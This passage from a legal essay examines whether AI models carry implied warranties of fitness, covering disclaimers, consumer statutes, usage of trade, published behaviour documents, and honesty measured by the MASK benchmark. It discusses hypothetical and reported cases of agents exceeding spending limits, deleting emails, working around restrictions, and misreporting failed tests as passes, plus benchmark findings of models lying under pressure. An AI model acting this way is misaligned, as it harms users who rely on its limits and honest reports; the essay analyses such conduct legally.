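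Cason also refused to hold OpenAI negligent merely for releasing a system it knew could make mistakes, because that would be strict liability. This reasoning does not apply to an implied warranty, which does not depend on fault. Her reasoning about what a reasonable reader would believe applies more easily, since fitness also depends on reasonable expectations.

In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into DeepSeek, alleging that the Chinese company had not warned users clearly, immediately and intelligibly that its chatbot could hallucinate. The authority closed the case around the start of 2026, after accepting binding commitments from DeepSeek to improve its warnings. It did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law.

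The Hangzhou court likewise treated conspicuous notice as one of the provider's duties. Italy and China thus require warnings as a minimum, whereas an American seller gives them mainly to protect itself. A provider that meets the Italian requirement has shown only that it did not mislead people about hallucinations, and its model could still be unfit.

### Whether users notice warnings

Hardly anyone reads the terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read much. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and reported that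 98% missed such clauses. Fortnow and Kim cite a study in which over 95% of participants did not read a contract.

If the conspicuousness test depended on what people actually notice, almost no disclaimer on a terms page would pass. Courts avoid this result by asking what a reasonable person ought to have noticed. But that standard is hard to justify when 998 shoppers in 1,000 behave the same way.

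Warnings inside the conversation can be more effective, especially if they are about the specific answer given. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect.

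General warnings seem less useful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on reasoning and estimation problems. They tested three measures against overreliance, one of them a disclaimer. The measures reduced overreliance but generally did not help people decide when to trust the advice. The disclaimer under a chat box has the same weakness, because it stays the same whether the model gives a correct dose or a dangerous one.

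Warnings in the answers themselves have become much rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, put 500 medical questions to successive models released between 2022 and 2025. They also gave models that accept images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. They searched the responses for phrases telling the user that the model was not a doctor or could not replace one. Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. For images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

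The study counted disclaimers but did not test whether people would have heeded them. Some of the disclaimers that disappeared were probably useless, since readers soon ignore a sentence they see under every answer. Newer models also make fewer medical errors. Even so, the decline in disclaimers weakens the provider's position in a warranty dispute, because a general disclaimer at the bottom of the screen does little to offset a confident reading of an X-ray.

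### Laws that limit disclaimers

Under the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a supplier that gives a consumer a written warranty on a product can't disclaim the implied warranties. At most, if the written warranty is a limited one, the supplier can restrict the implied warranties to the same reasonable period. If the toy company gives a one-year written warranty on its talking bear, the bear must also be merchantable for that year. The Act covers tangible consumer products, so it doesn't apply to the provider of a hosted assistant unless a court treats the assistant as part of a tangible product. Perversely, the Act leaves a supplier free to disclaim all implied warranties if it gives no written warranty.

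California's Song-Beverly Consumer Warranty Act adds requirements for "as is" sales of consumer goods. Fortnow and Kim reproduce the provision. A conspicuous writing attached to the goods must tell the buyer, before the sale and in simple language, that:

- the seller is selling the goods "as is" or "with all faults";
- the buyer bears the entire risk as to their quality and performance;
- the buyer will pay for all necessary servicing or repair if they prove defective.

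All three providers chose California law for their American terms. Their disclaimers satisfy the first requirement and arguably the second, since OpenAI and Anthropic tell users that they use the services or output at their own risk. None mentions the cost of repairs or is attached to any goods. The disclaimers would probably fail if a California court classified a consumer assistant as consumer goods, so the providers are relying on the assistant being a service.

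Massachusetts, Maryland and several other states go further and refuse to enforce exclusions of the implied warranties against consumers. The Massachusetts statute mentions services as well as goods. These laws help a subscriber only if she has an implied warranty, which depends on how the dispute about classification is resolved.

Freilich explains in *Implied Terms in the Sale Of Goods Act 1895* (1995) that sellers had easily avoided the implied terms by contract, often against buyers with much less bargaining power. Britain restricted this practice in consumer sales in 1973, and Australia did so in 1974. Today a UK trader can't exclude a consumer's right to digital content of satisfactory quality or, if the contract is for a service, to reasonable care and skill. Between businesses, British law generally allows exclusions of quality terms if they are reasonable, so a deployer could still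 challenge one as unreasonable.

Australia's consumer guarantees also cannot be excluded by contract, and misleading consumers about them is itself unlawful. The Federal Court ordered Valve to pay A$3 million for misleading Steam customers about their rights, including refund rights. An "as is" clause aimed at Australian consumers could therefore expose a provider to a penalty as well as being void.

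The EU allows exceptions under stricter conditions. Under Directive 2019/770, digital content or a digital service may fall short of the normal standard if the trader specifically told the consumer, when they made the contract, which characteristic fell short. The consumer must also have expressly and separately accepted this, for example by ticking a box that covers nothing else. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would not qualify, because it identifies no particular characteristic and the consumer is not asked to accept it. A separate box beside the statement "This assistant is not reliable enough for children's medicine doses" might qualify.

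### Known defects

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act, the duty of satisfactory quality does not cover a fault that the trader specifically drew to the consumer's attention before the contract. If a shop points out a torn lining before selling a jacket, the buyer cannot later complain about the tear but can still complain about a faulty zip. For digital content, the duty also does not cover faults that a reasonable examination of a trial version would have revealed.

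Applied to models, this rule favours detailed disclosure. If a provider tells customers before they pay that its assistant often misreads handwritten prescriptions, it could use that disclosure to defend against a complaint about misread prescriptions, but not one about tax. A general statement that the assistant makes mistakes is like a shop announcing that some of its clothes have faults, without giving buyers a way to avoid the faulty ones.

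The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, proposed a related rule in its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2010). A party that transfers software for payment would warrant that the software contains no material hidden defects the party knew of at the time, and could not disclaim this warranty. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, usually opponents, jointly objected to the draft. The Principles do not bind courts, and few courts have adopted this rule.

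The rule would apply to faults that a provider has found and kept to itself, but it would not make providers liable for every hallucination, because the general tendency is no longer hidden. Suppose internal tests show that a model regularly confuses two drugs with similar names, and the provider releases it without telling anyone. An ordinary user could not be expected to find this fault, and a warning that the model "can make mistakes" does not disclose it. Like tort liability, the rule could discourage testing, but a provider that skipped tests would often be liable for negligence instead. It would also struggle to sell to hospitals or banks, which ask for test results.

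### Whether courts should enforce the terms

Fortnow and Kim argue that courts should not treat standard terms for AI products as contracts, because companies draft them alone, offer them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and use them to replace the more balanced rules that legislatures chose. They would apply product liability law to all AI systems, and the UCC to AI products and, by analogy, to services where appropriate. Terms of service would count as company policies, and only the parts about licences and permitted use would bind customers. For example, in the terms for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, a sentence restricting the software to Alexa devices would be enforceable, but one that incorporates several other documents would not.

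Fortnow and Kim usefully compare ChatGPT's disclaimer with the one for Google Sheets. Google disclaims accuracy for its spreadsheet even though the program hardly ever miscalculates. ChatGPT has nearly identical terms but was wrong far more often when they wrote, so customers can't judge a product's quality from such disclaimers. Fortnow and Kim also note that "as is" clauses are common for free services and test versions but much less so for paid products.

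Defenders of freedom of contract would reply that customers pay for protection whether they want it or not. Suppose one subscriber in 1,000 loses $2,000 each month through a wrong answer. A provider that had to compensate them would need about $2 more a month from every subscriber, raising a $20 plan to $22. Someone who uses the assistant only to write birthday poems would pay the extra $2 without benefiting from it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Easterbrook similarly treated the terms of software licences as part of the product that buyers choose at a given price. On this account, not every customer needs to read the terms, because a minority who compare them will push companies to compete.

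This argument is strong for a bank that negotiates its own contract but weak for ordinary subscribers. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 open the terms, too few to push providers to improve them, and Pandit and colleagues found no service that competed by offering a warranty. A subscriber also cannot judge whether saving $2 is a good bargain unless she knows how often the assistant causes losses, which is not stated in the terms. The provider is better able to find out how often losses occur and reduce them.

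Anthropic tells American consumers that it would not offer its services without the limits on its liability, yet it sells the same assistant in Europe on terms that preserve rights to satisfactory quality and fitness. This shows that a provider can stay in business without excluding every warranty. The comparison is imperfect, because the European terms still cap other liabilities at six months' fees or €100, and American litigation can be far more expensive.

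Fortnow and Kim's proposal has its own problems. Consumers don't read the terms for printers or airline tickets either, so it is unclear why only AI companies should be unable to enforce theirs. Refusing to enforce nearly all standard terms would also void honest, useful limits, such as a clear statement that a cheap model is unsuitable for medical questions. The EU's rule on separate acceptance deals with both problems better. The user who writes only poems could tick a box and pay $20, and the parent who wants to ask about medicine would learn before paying that she should choose another product.

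## How a standard of behaviour becomes an implied expectation

Most warranty disputes are about whether a product works. Users of AI models also care about how the product behaves, such as whether an assistant invents facts, helps a stranger harm them, or spends their money without asking. Providers seldom promise anything definite about such behaviour. Under American sales law, conduct that nobody promised can still become part of what the seller owes in four ways: through usage of trade, the rule that goods must pass without objection in the trade, consumers' reasonable expectations, and statutes that set a minimum.

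### Usage of trade

A dog seller who must hand over pedigree papers is bound by a usage of trade. Section 1-303 of the UCC (New York State Senate, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, 2014) defines a usage of trade as a practice that a trade observes so regularly "as to justify an expectation that it will be observed" in the transaction at hand. Regularity alone is not enough, so if every AI company happened to answer customers' emails within an hour, a customer would not automatically be entitled to count on it.

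According to the drafters' comments on an earlier version of the test, published by the Hawaii State Legislature, a usage need not be ancient or universal, as English law once required of a custom. New practices count, and it is enough if "the great majority of decent dealers" follow them, even if a few cut corners. This helps users of AI, since hardly any practice in the industry is more than a few years old.

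A trade usage can even qualify a written contract term. In *Nanakuli Paving v. Shell Oil* (1981), a paving company in Hawaii had agreed to buy asphalt at Shell's posted price at the time of delivery. When Shell raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton, the company argued that local suppliers customarily held the old price for work a paver had already bid on. The jury found for the paver, the trial judge set the verdict aside, and a federal appeals court reinstated it. Shell belonged to a different trade from the other suppliers, but it did business in the same place and should have known how they treated pavers.

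A party who relies on a trade usage must prove it as a fact and give the other side advance notice. In *Custom in the Courts*, Bernstein (2015) collected 173 sales disputes from 1970 to 2007 that involved usage, and could examine the evidence in 103 of them. In most, the only proof was testimony from the parties or their employees. Experts appeared in at most 31.5%, and nobody produced data on how often the trade followed the alleged practice. Bernstein concludes that courts should rely much less on usage, at least between businesses. Users of AI models could offer better evidence, because anyone can give the same task to six assistants 100 times each and count how often each one follows the alleged practice.

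Even good statistics would not settle whether a court should recognise a usage. Providers could use the same doctrine against their customers, since a usage can exclude an implied warranty as well as create one. All six services that Pandit and colleagues examined disclaim warranties, so a provider might argue that the trade sells AI models without them. *Recognizing Usages of Trade* (McGowan, 2002) discusses a similar argument about software licences that buyers saw only after paying. McGowan argues that a widespread practice on one side of the market should not be enough by itself, because a used-car dealer could then defend winding back the odometer by showing that other dealers did it too. In his view, the court should also consider whether the practice produces large enough gains that the winners could compensate the losers.

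McGowan also found that judges' own assumptions affect which usages they recognise. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to enforce such licence terms between two software businesses, although their past dealings substantially supported the seller. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court enforced similar terms in *Mortenson*, the case about the faulty bidding program, on what McGowan considers much weaker evidence. Judges had become familiar with the practice by then. Judges who use AI assistants every day may likewise find it easier to accept that people rely on certain behaviour.

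A warranty that arises from usage is implied, so a seller can exclude it, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms expressly do so. But usage also helps establish what an agreement's words mean. As Bernstein explains, courts often let a usage qualify a written term unless it would negate the term entirely, and it is unclear whether a general clause can exclude every usage. So if a company sells an assistant that "acts on your behalf", usage might still help define that phrase.

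### The trade's objections and the buyer's expectations

The requirement that goods pass without objection in the trade can also cover behaviour. The buyer needs to prove only that people in the trade would regard goods like these as faulty, not that a separate custom exists. For example, app stores and business customers would object to a calculator app that secretly copies its user's contacts, even if it gets every sum right. The weakness of this route is that people in the trade may not object to a fault common to the whole trade.

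Consumers' expectations offer a way around that problem. The most developed argument of this kind is about privacy and security in connected devices, such as video doorbells. Elvy (2023), in *Commercial Law as a Source of Privacy and Cybersecurity Protection*, argues that a device can be unmerchantable because it is insecure, even if it performs its basic function. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises, but the statute it enforces gives consumers no right to sue. Elvy wants the implied warranty to fill that gap.

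The argument starts from the warranty's purpose, which is to protect what buyers reasonably expect. Connected devices work by collecting data about their owners, who expect the company to keep it safe. The UCC's list of requirements for merchantability is open-ended, so a court can add security for modern goods. Elvy relies on *In re Carrier IQ* (2015), a dispute about software on mobile phones. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss a merchantability claim even though the phones could still make calls, reasoning that consumers expect to communicate "without having a third party surreptitiously intercept and transmit those communications".

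*Carrier IQ* is a useful precedent because it treats what a product must not do as part of its quality. The same reasoning could apply to an assistant that writes good emails but forwards them to strangers. However, the ruling came early in the case, and the judge did not decide whether the phones were unmerchantable.

Elvy acknowledges several difficulties:

- The fault may lie in a service rather than in the goods. In a case about VTech's internet-connected toys, a federal court dismissed a merchantability claim because it concerned a defective online service. Elvy would apply Article 2 to all the software and services that a device needs in order to work. This would help the family with the talking bear, but not someone who subscribes to an assistant without buying any device.
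- The buyer usually has to show that the defect existed at the time of sale, whereas many security holes appear later. Elvy suggests that the warranty should adapt, because the seller keeps control of the device through updates.
- Sellers can disclaim the warranty, although at least 16 states and the District of Columbia restrict disclaimers or limits on remedies in consumer sales.
- A buyer whose data nobody has misused may struggle to show a loss. One answer is that she paid for a secure device and received a less valuable one.

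Another problem is that Elvy would have courts consider facts about the company, such as frequent security training for employees, as well as facts about the device, such as whether it has a distinctive password and good encryption. The facts about the company fit negligence better than a warranty, because a doorbell's fitness for use depends on how secure it is, not on how well the company trained its staff. A warranty for an AI model should likewise cover what the model does, and the provider's procedures should count only as evidence of that.

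### Statutes that set a minimum

Legislation can make an expectation much easier to prove, because a buyer can reasonably assume that a product on sale is legal. Since 2020 California has required manufacturers to give connected devices reasonable security features, and for many devices a unique password is enough. The statute creates no private right to sue, however. A buyer might argue that a device without the required features does not pass without objection in the trade, but a court could reply that this would allow a suit the legislature had declined to create. Elvy accepts that a statute's weight may depend on whether it rules out private claims.

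For EU consumers, Directive 2019/770 explicitly treats existing law as relevant to fitness. In the United States, section 2-314 contains no such provision, so the buyer must explain why a public duty should affect a private contract.

### Choosing what the law should assume

In contract theory, a warranty that applies unless the parties agree otherwise is a default rule. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) distinguishes two ways of choosing one. The more familiar way is to supply the term that most parties would have chosen, which saves them the cost of writing it. Suppose 90 of every 100 subscribers would agree with their provider that an assistant must ask before spending money, and departing from the default costs $1 per contract. A default that it must ask then costs $10 in total, because the other ten subscribers and their provider depart from it, whereas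 the opposite default costs $90.

The other way is to choose a rule that the better-informed party will want to avoid, so that it has to reveal what it knows. Ayres and Gertner called this a penalty default. One of their examples was *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier was late delivering a broken crankshaft and a mill stood idle. The mill's owners could not recover their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill would stop without the shaft. This rule gives a miller who would lose a lot from a delay a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more. Eric Posner later argued that contract law contains no true penalty defaults and that such cases have other explanations. Even if he is right about existing law, a penalty default is still a sensible way to design a new rule.

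The provider of an AI model usually knows more about it than users do, because the provider has the test results and the records of past failures. A penalty default would hold the provider to the standard that users expect unless it told them specifically where the model fell short. American law implies the warranty but lets the provider disclaim it with the words "as is", without disclosing anything about the model. The EU's rule on separate acceptance works much better as a penalty default, because the trader has to identify the characteristic that is below standard.

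The two approaches can conflict when users want different things. Nearly everyone wants an assistant to ask before emptying a bank account, so the majority's preference is obvious. People disagree much more about which dangerous requests it should refuse, so the majority's preference on that question may be hard to discover.

### Published behaviour documents

Providers already publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic calls its comparable document for Claude a constitution. A disappointed user could cite these documents as an express promise or as evidence of a usage of trade.

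These documents are mostly too weak to count as promises. Few subscribers have read them, so it is hard to argue that they formed part of the basis of the bargain. Their wording is also cautious. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* lists what the company wants its current models to be, including safe, ethical and helpful. The full text, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", so a buyer who has read it can hardly claim that Anthropic guaranteed those ideals.

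In the same passage, Anthropic makes a firmer commitment to be open about the ways Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in the system cards it publishes. This promise concerns the company's own conduct, so the company is able to keep it. If Anthropic concealed a serious fault it had found, it would break this promise more clearly than a misbehaving model would break any promise about behaviour.

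According to the legal scholar Yuval Shany in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, another obstacle to treating the constitution as a product specification is that it gives little information about how Anthropic uses it in training and describes the company's more specific guidelines only briefly and abstractly. Those guidelines may determine where Claude draws the line on medical or legal advice, so users cannot tell from the public document alone what to expect.

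A published specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec is limited evidence of a trade usage, because it sets out what one company is aiming for, while a usage consists of what the trade does. Under the UCC, the interpretation of a trade code that embodies a usage is a question of law for the judge, but the Model Spec is not a trade code because no other company has agreed to it. If several providers publish the same standard and tests show that their models usually meet it, the documents help to show that the behaviour is deliberate and that users are justified in expecting it.

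Safety frameworks have less to do with what a subscriber buys. Developers use them to describe how they will test for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of capability. The frameworks may show that testing before release is common in the industry, but they contain little about whether an assistant will follow an instruction.

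The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, looks more like a trade code because many providers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though Meta refused. Independent experts drafted it to help providers comply with the AI Act, and its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories commit to measures such as documenting their models and, for the most capable ones, assessing and reducing systemic risks. These commitments are for regulators, businesses that build on the models, and the public, and none amounts to an express promise to a subscriber.

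The Code could still have some influence on a European consumer dispute, because Directive 2019/770 refers to industry codes of conduct where no technical standards exist. A provider might object that an instrument prepared under the AI Act is not an industry code. Even if the Code qualifies, it would be of little help in a dispute over a wrong tax answer or an unwanted purchase. In the United States, it might help prove that careful providers assess certain risks, but it would not establish that a model sold in Ohio must behave in a particular way.

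### Whether publishing should create liability

If courts treat published standards as promises, companies have a reason to publish less. Suppose one provider announces that its assistant should always ask before making a purchase, and a competitor publishes nothing. If both assistants buy a $900 coat without asking, it seems perverse for only the first provider to be liable. Lawyers would respond by making every published standard vague, and the public would know less about the models. Similarly, American rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs.

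This is a good reason not to treat every stated aim as a warranty. It is a weaker objection to usage of trade, because a usage binds even companies that published nothing, as long as they knew or should have known of the practice. In the example, a court that found a regular practice of asking before purchases could hold both providers to it, and the competitor would then gain no advantage by staying silent.

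Publishing a detailed standard of behaviour, and having test results that meet it, can also help a provider in court. Under the comments that the D.C. Council publishes, evidence that a seller took care in making its goods is relevant to whether it broke the warranty.

Courts should treat factual claims differently. If a provider writes that its assistant *does* ask before every purchase, it has described the product, and customers may rely on that description whether it appears in an advertisement or a policy document. The objection is also weaker where the law requires publication. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, so those companies cannot avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing.

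### An agent that keeps to its instructions

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending emails, editing files or buying things. Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a hotel room for no more than $200 and gives it access to her email. It books a room for $260 and deletes 400 old messages because her mailbox is too full to receive the confirmation. Nobody explicitly told her that the agent would keep to her limits, but almost any user would assume it.

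Staying within the limits a user sets is one of the easier standards to imply. The court does not have to invent the limits, and the agent's records usually show what it did. The law already requires human agents to act only within the authority they have been given. Software is not an agent in that legal sense, but a company that sells a product as an "agent" can expect customers to draw the comparison. OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour documents also call for models to stay within the scope that people have authorised.

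An American ruling makes the expectation more important. Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI agent that shops on Amazon's website for its users. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under an anti-hacking statute, because the user accesses the site and the agent is her tool, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*. If courts extend this reasoning, a user could have to answer for things her agent did against her wishes. That is a strong reason to let her hold the provider responsible when the agent departs from her instructions.

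The ruling may not extend far. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) quotes the court as saying "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and stresses that Perplexity's own servers never accessed Amazon's systems directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ if the company had more control over its agent. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does.

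The user's simplest claim may not need a trade usage. If the product has a switch labelled "Ask before buying" and the agent buys the room without asking, the label is a false description of the product. Even without a switch, an agent that disregards a clear spending limit is arguably unfit for the ordinary purpose of carrying out instructions. In the United States, both claims depend on a court applying sales law to a hosted agent, at least by analogy.

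A usage matters more when the instructions are incomplete. Suppose a user asks for a hotel near the station without mentioning a price, and five leading agents normally ask for confirmation before spending more than $20, $50, $50, $100 and $200 respectively. There is no single standard, but under the drafters' comments, a person who proves a varying usage is entitled to at least the minimum it demonstrates. The user could therefore expect to be asked before a $260 booking, since all five agents would ask, but not before a $60 one, since two of them would not.

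Her own history with the agent might count for more. Under section 1-303, repeated conduct that the other party knows about and accepts without objection is a course of performance, which prevails over a usage of trade. If the agent has asked before each of her last 40 purchases, she has good grounds to expect it to ask again. But if she has watched it delete old messages every week and never complained, the provider can argue that she accepted this.

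### What repeated lapses prove

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents had gone beyond their instructions, sometimes by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A provider could argue that these lapses disprove any usage, since users cannot justifiably expect behaviour that even the leading companies fail to secure. A user could reply that the lapses show only that some products are defective.

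The answer depends partly on how common lapses are. The table assumes that a million people each give an agent 30 tasks a month and that lapses are independent of one another.

| Lapse rate per task | Chance that a user sees at least one in a month | Total lapses in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 79% | 1,500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

At a rate of 1 in 20, it would be hard to call obedience a regular practice. At 1 in 100,000, agents follow their instructions about as regularly as any trade follows its customs, even though an agent does something its user had not authorised 300 times a month. A usage can therefore be well established despite a long list of incidents. The companies' disclosures cannot show which row is closest to the truth, because they describe individual incidents without giving a rate for ordinary use. Many of the incidents also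 occurred in testing or internal use, where conditions can differ from those customers encounter.

How a trade reacts to a lapse is also evidence of what customers can expect. If a shoe shop occasionally sends the wrong size but apologises and replaces the shoes, customers can still expect the right size. OpenAI and Anthropic presented their agents' conduct as misbehaviour to investigate, not as a normal feature of the product. This supports the view that agents are supposed to keep to their instructions and that those in these incidents fell short. If providers began telling customers that agents routinely exceed their permissions, and customers bought them on that understanding, that would be evidence against this view.

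Even a very high lapse rate would defeat only the claim based on usage. If every agent on the market exceeded its user's spending limit once in 20 tasks, there would be no regular practice of obedience, but the agents might still be unfit for making purchases. The provider could narrow the purpose for which it sells the agent by stating, on the screen where a user connects her bank card, that the agent sometimes exceeds spending limits and that she should use a card with a low balance.

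## Honesty as an implied expectation

An agent that books a $260 room when its user set a $200 limit has broken an instruction. If it then reports that the room cost $200, it has also misled her, and she may not notice either fault until her bank statement arrives. People can work around many of a model's weaknesses as long as it honestly reports what it has done and found. Whether they are entitled to expect that honesty when no one has promised it depends on what honesty means.

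### Five meanings of honesty

People use the word for at least five things. The table gives an example of each failure.

| Meaning | Example of a failure | Could a user expect it in every use? |
|---|---|---|
| Being accurate | The model gives last year's tax threshold because its data are out of date | No; the accuracy she can expect depends on the use |
| Not asserting what the model has reason to disbelieve | It tests a program, two tests fail, and it reports that all of them passed | Yes, for every sincere statement |
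| Showing uncertainty | Two timetables conflict, and it gives one departure time without mentioning the other | No; mainly where a mistake would matter |
| Not flattering the user into error | She asks whether to invest her savings in a friend's restaurant, and it praises a plan that plainly loses money | Yes, whenever she asks for an assessment |
| Not posing as human | She sincerely asks whether she is talking to a person, and it answers yes | Yes |

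Honesty in the narrow sense means not asserting what the model has reason to disbelieve, and it is independent of accuracy. A model that repeats an error from its source is honest but wrong. If its source lists a shop's closing time as five and it answers six to please the user, it is dishonest, even if the shop has just extended its hours to six.

The need to signal uncertainty varies more from request to request. Someone who wants 20 possible names for a café doesn't need confidence estimates, but a parent asking about a medicine dose does. Flattery can mislead without saying anything false, for example by praising the menu in a restaurant plan and leaving out the rent. Users can object to flattery if they asked for an assessment, but hardly if they asked only for encouragement.

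A user also needs to know whether she is talking to a person, because this affects what she reveals and how far she trusts the reply. The EU AI Act requires companies to inform people that they are dealing with a chatbot. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) point out in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that this notice does not indicate whether the answers are true.

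### The argument from ordinary use

The case for making honesty part of fitness has three premises:

1. Nearly every use of a general-purpose model depends on the user being able to rely on its sincere statements, meaning those it presents as true and not as fiction or play.
2. Providers state that they train their models to be honest.
3. Testers can measure honesty separately from accuracy.

If these are right, a seriously dishonest model is unfit for its ordinary purposes, whichever purposes those are.

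The first premise is the most important because it avoids the dispute over which uses are ordinary. The tax question, the letter and the dose all depend on sincere statements. Even someone who wants only birthday poems relies on the assistant's report that it has saved the file.

The second premise is weaker, because the published behaviour documents that set honesty as an aim are hardly promises. They do make it hard for a provider to argue that it did not expect its customers to rely on that honesty. The usual warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", does not help the provider much either, because it prepares users for errors but not for a model that reports a failed test as a pass. Likewise, a bank's warning that its clerks may miscount cash does not cover a clerk who misstates a balance he has just read.

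A court could apply a standard of honesty only if it could measure whether a model met it, although being measurable is no reason to impose a standard. The court could compare the model's statement with the information the model had. It would not have to decide whether a model can lie in the way a person does, and nobody would need to prove an intention to deceive.

Honesty matters in addition to accuracy because a dishonest answer, besides being wrong, deprives the user of the warning she needs to protect herself. A user who learns that the model could not open a document can read it herself, but she probably won't if the model reports that it read the document and found no problems. The law also tolerates some inaccuracy because no model has complete information, but that does not excuse a statement that contradicts information in the model's context.

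### Fiction, personas and negotiation

If a novelist asks a model for a letter in which a swindler deceives a widow, every sentence in the letter may be false, but the model has not misled the novelist because it does not present any of them as true. The same applies to role-play, as long as the user knows it is role-play. A model playing a Paris waiter for a language learner may assure her that the soup is fresh. But if she breaks off to ask whether the mushrooms in her own kitchen are safe to eat, she is asking sincerely and can expect an honest answer. The boundary is less clear in companion apps, where a user may gradually stop treating the character as fictional.

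Suppose a furniture shop builds a model into a sales assistant called Max and instructs it to discuss only the shop's own sofas. Shoppers know that sales staff promote their employer's goods, so neither the name nor the narrow range of topics misleads them. But Max would mislead them if the shop told it to claim that only one sofa is left when the warehouse holds 200. The shop is the obvious defendant, because it wrote the lie and consumer protection law already forbids it. The shop has little basis for a complaint against the provider, since the model followed its instructions, and the shopper usually has no contract with the provider. An implied warranty of honesty would therefore add little to the shopper's existing rights in this case.

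A negotiating agent may deceive the person on the other side of the deal. Suppose a woman asks an agent to sell her car for $9,500 and tells it she would accept $8,000. If the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent can avoid lying by declining to answer. The ethics rules for American lawyers generally treat even a false statement about the price a client would accept as ordinary bargaining. But inventing a rival bid of $9,000 is a false statement of fact and may be fraud. The owner might have to answer for that fraud, so she can reasonably expect her agent not to commit it unless she tells it to. She can also expect the agent to report honestly every offer it receives, however hard it bargains.

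### How testers measure honesty

Many tests that developers present as measures of honesty really measure knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test to separate the two. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It has about 1,500 examples, each concerning a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has three steps:

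1. The testers give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation in which a false statement would serve some goal.
2. They ask about the same proposition three times without the pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. A second language model converts each response into a definite value, and a program compares the values. Comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief measures honesty, and comparing the belief with the known answer measures accuracy.

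Suppose the poverty rate is 11.4%. A model that gives it as 9% both with and without pressure is honest but inaccurate. If another model answers 11.4% when asked neutrally and 5% under pressure, its belief is accurate but it has lied, by Ren and colleagues' definition. They do not count a statement as a lie if the model has no consistent belief.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and evasive answers don't count as lies, so the score can look generous. A model that lies in 30 cases out of 100, evades in 30 and is truthful in 40 scores 70%.

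Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63%, and no model was openly honest in more than 46%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a buyer could not assume that a more capable model was more honest. These results date from March 2025 and don't describe what a subscriber gets today, because providers have since replaced the models.

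The method is reasonably reliable. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time. An error rate of about one in seven is too high to settle a single user's complaint, but low enough to distinguish 27% from 63%.

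A court would still have to interpret the scores carefully. Like a crash test, MASK applies pressure on purpose, so its scores don't measure how often models lie in everyday use. Also, only the cases in which a model misleads its own user count toward a warranty claim. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. In one, the model receives private facts and instructions that encourage it to tell the user something false, much like Max and the sofas. In another, someone asks the model to produce disinformation. A customer who orders a misleading press release and receives one has no complaint about fitness, although the people who read it may have one.

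The benchmark also leaves out obvious role-play, fiction, matters of opinion and lies by omission. It would therefore miss an assistant that praises the menu in a restaurant's business plan but doesn't mention the rent. A separate test for flattery could give a model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its assessments.

### Why training rewards guessing

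When a model guesses, its fault is presenting the guess as knowledge, not contradicting something it has reason to believe. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, gave an influential account of why models do this. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

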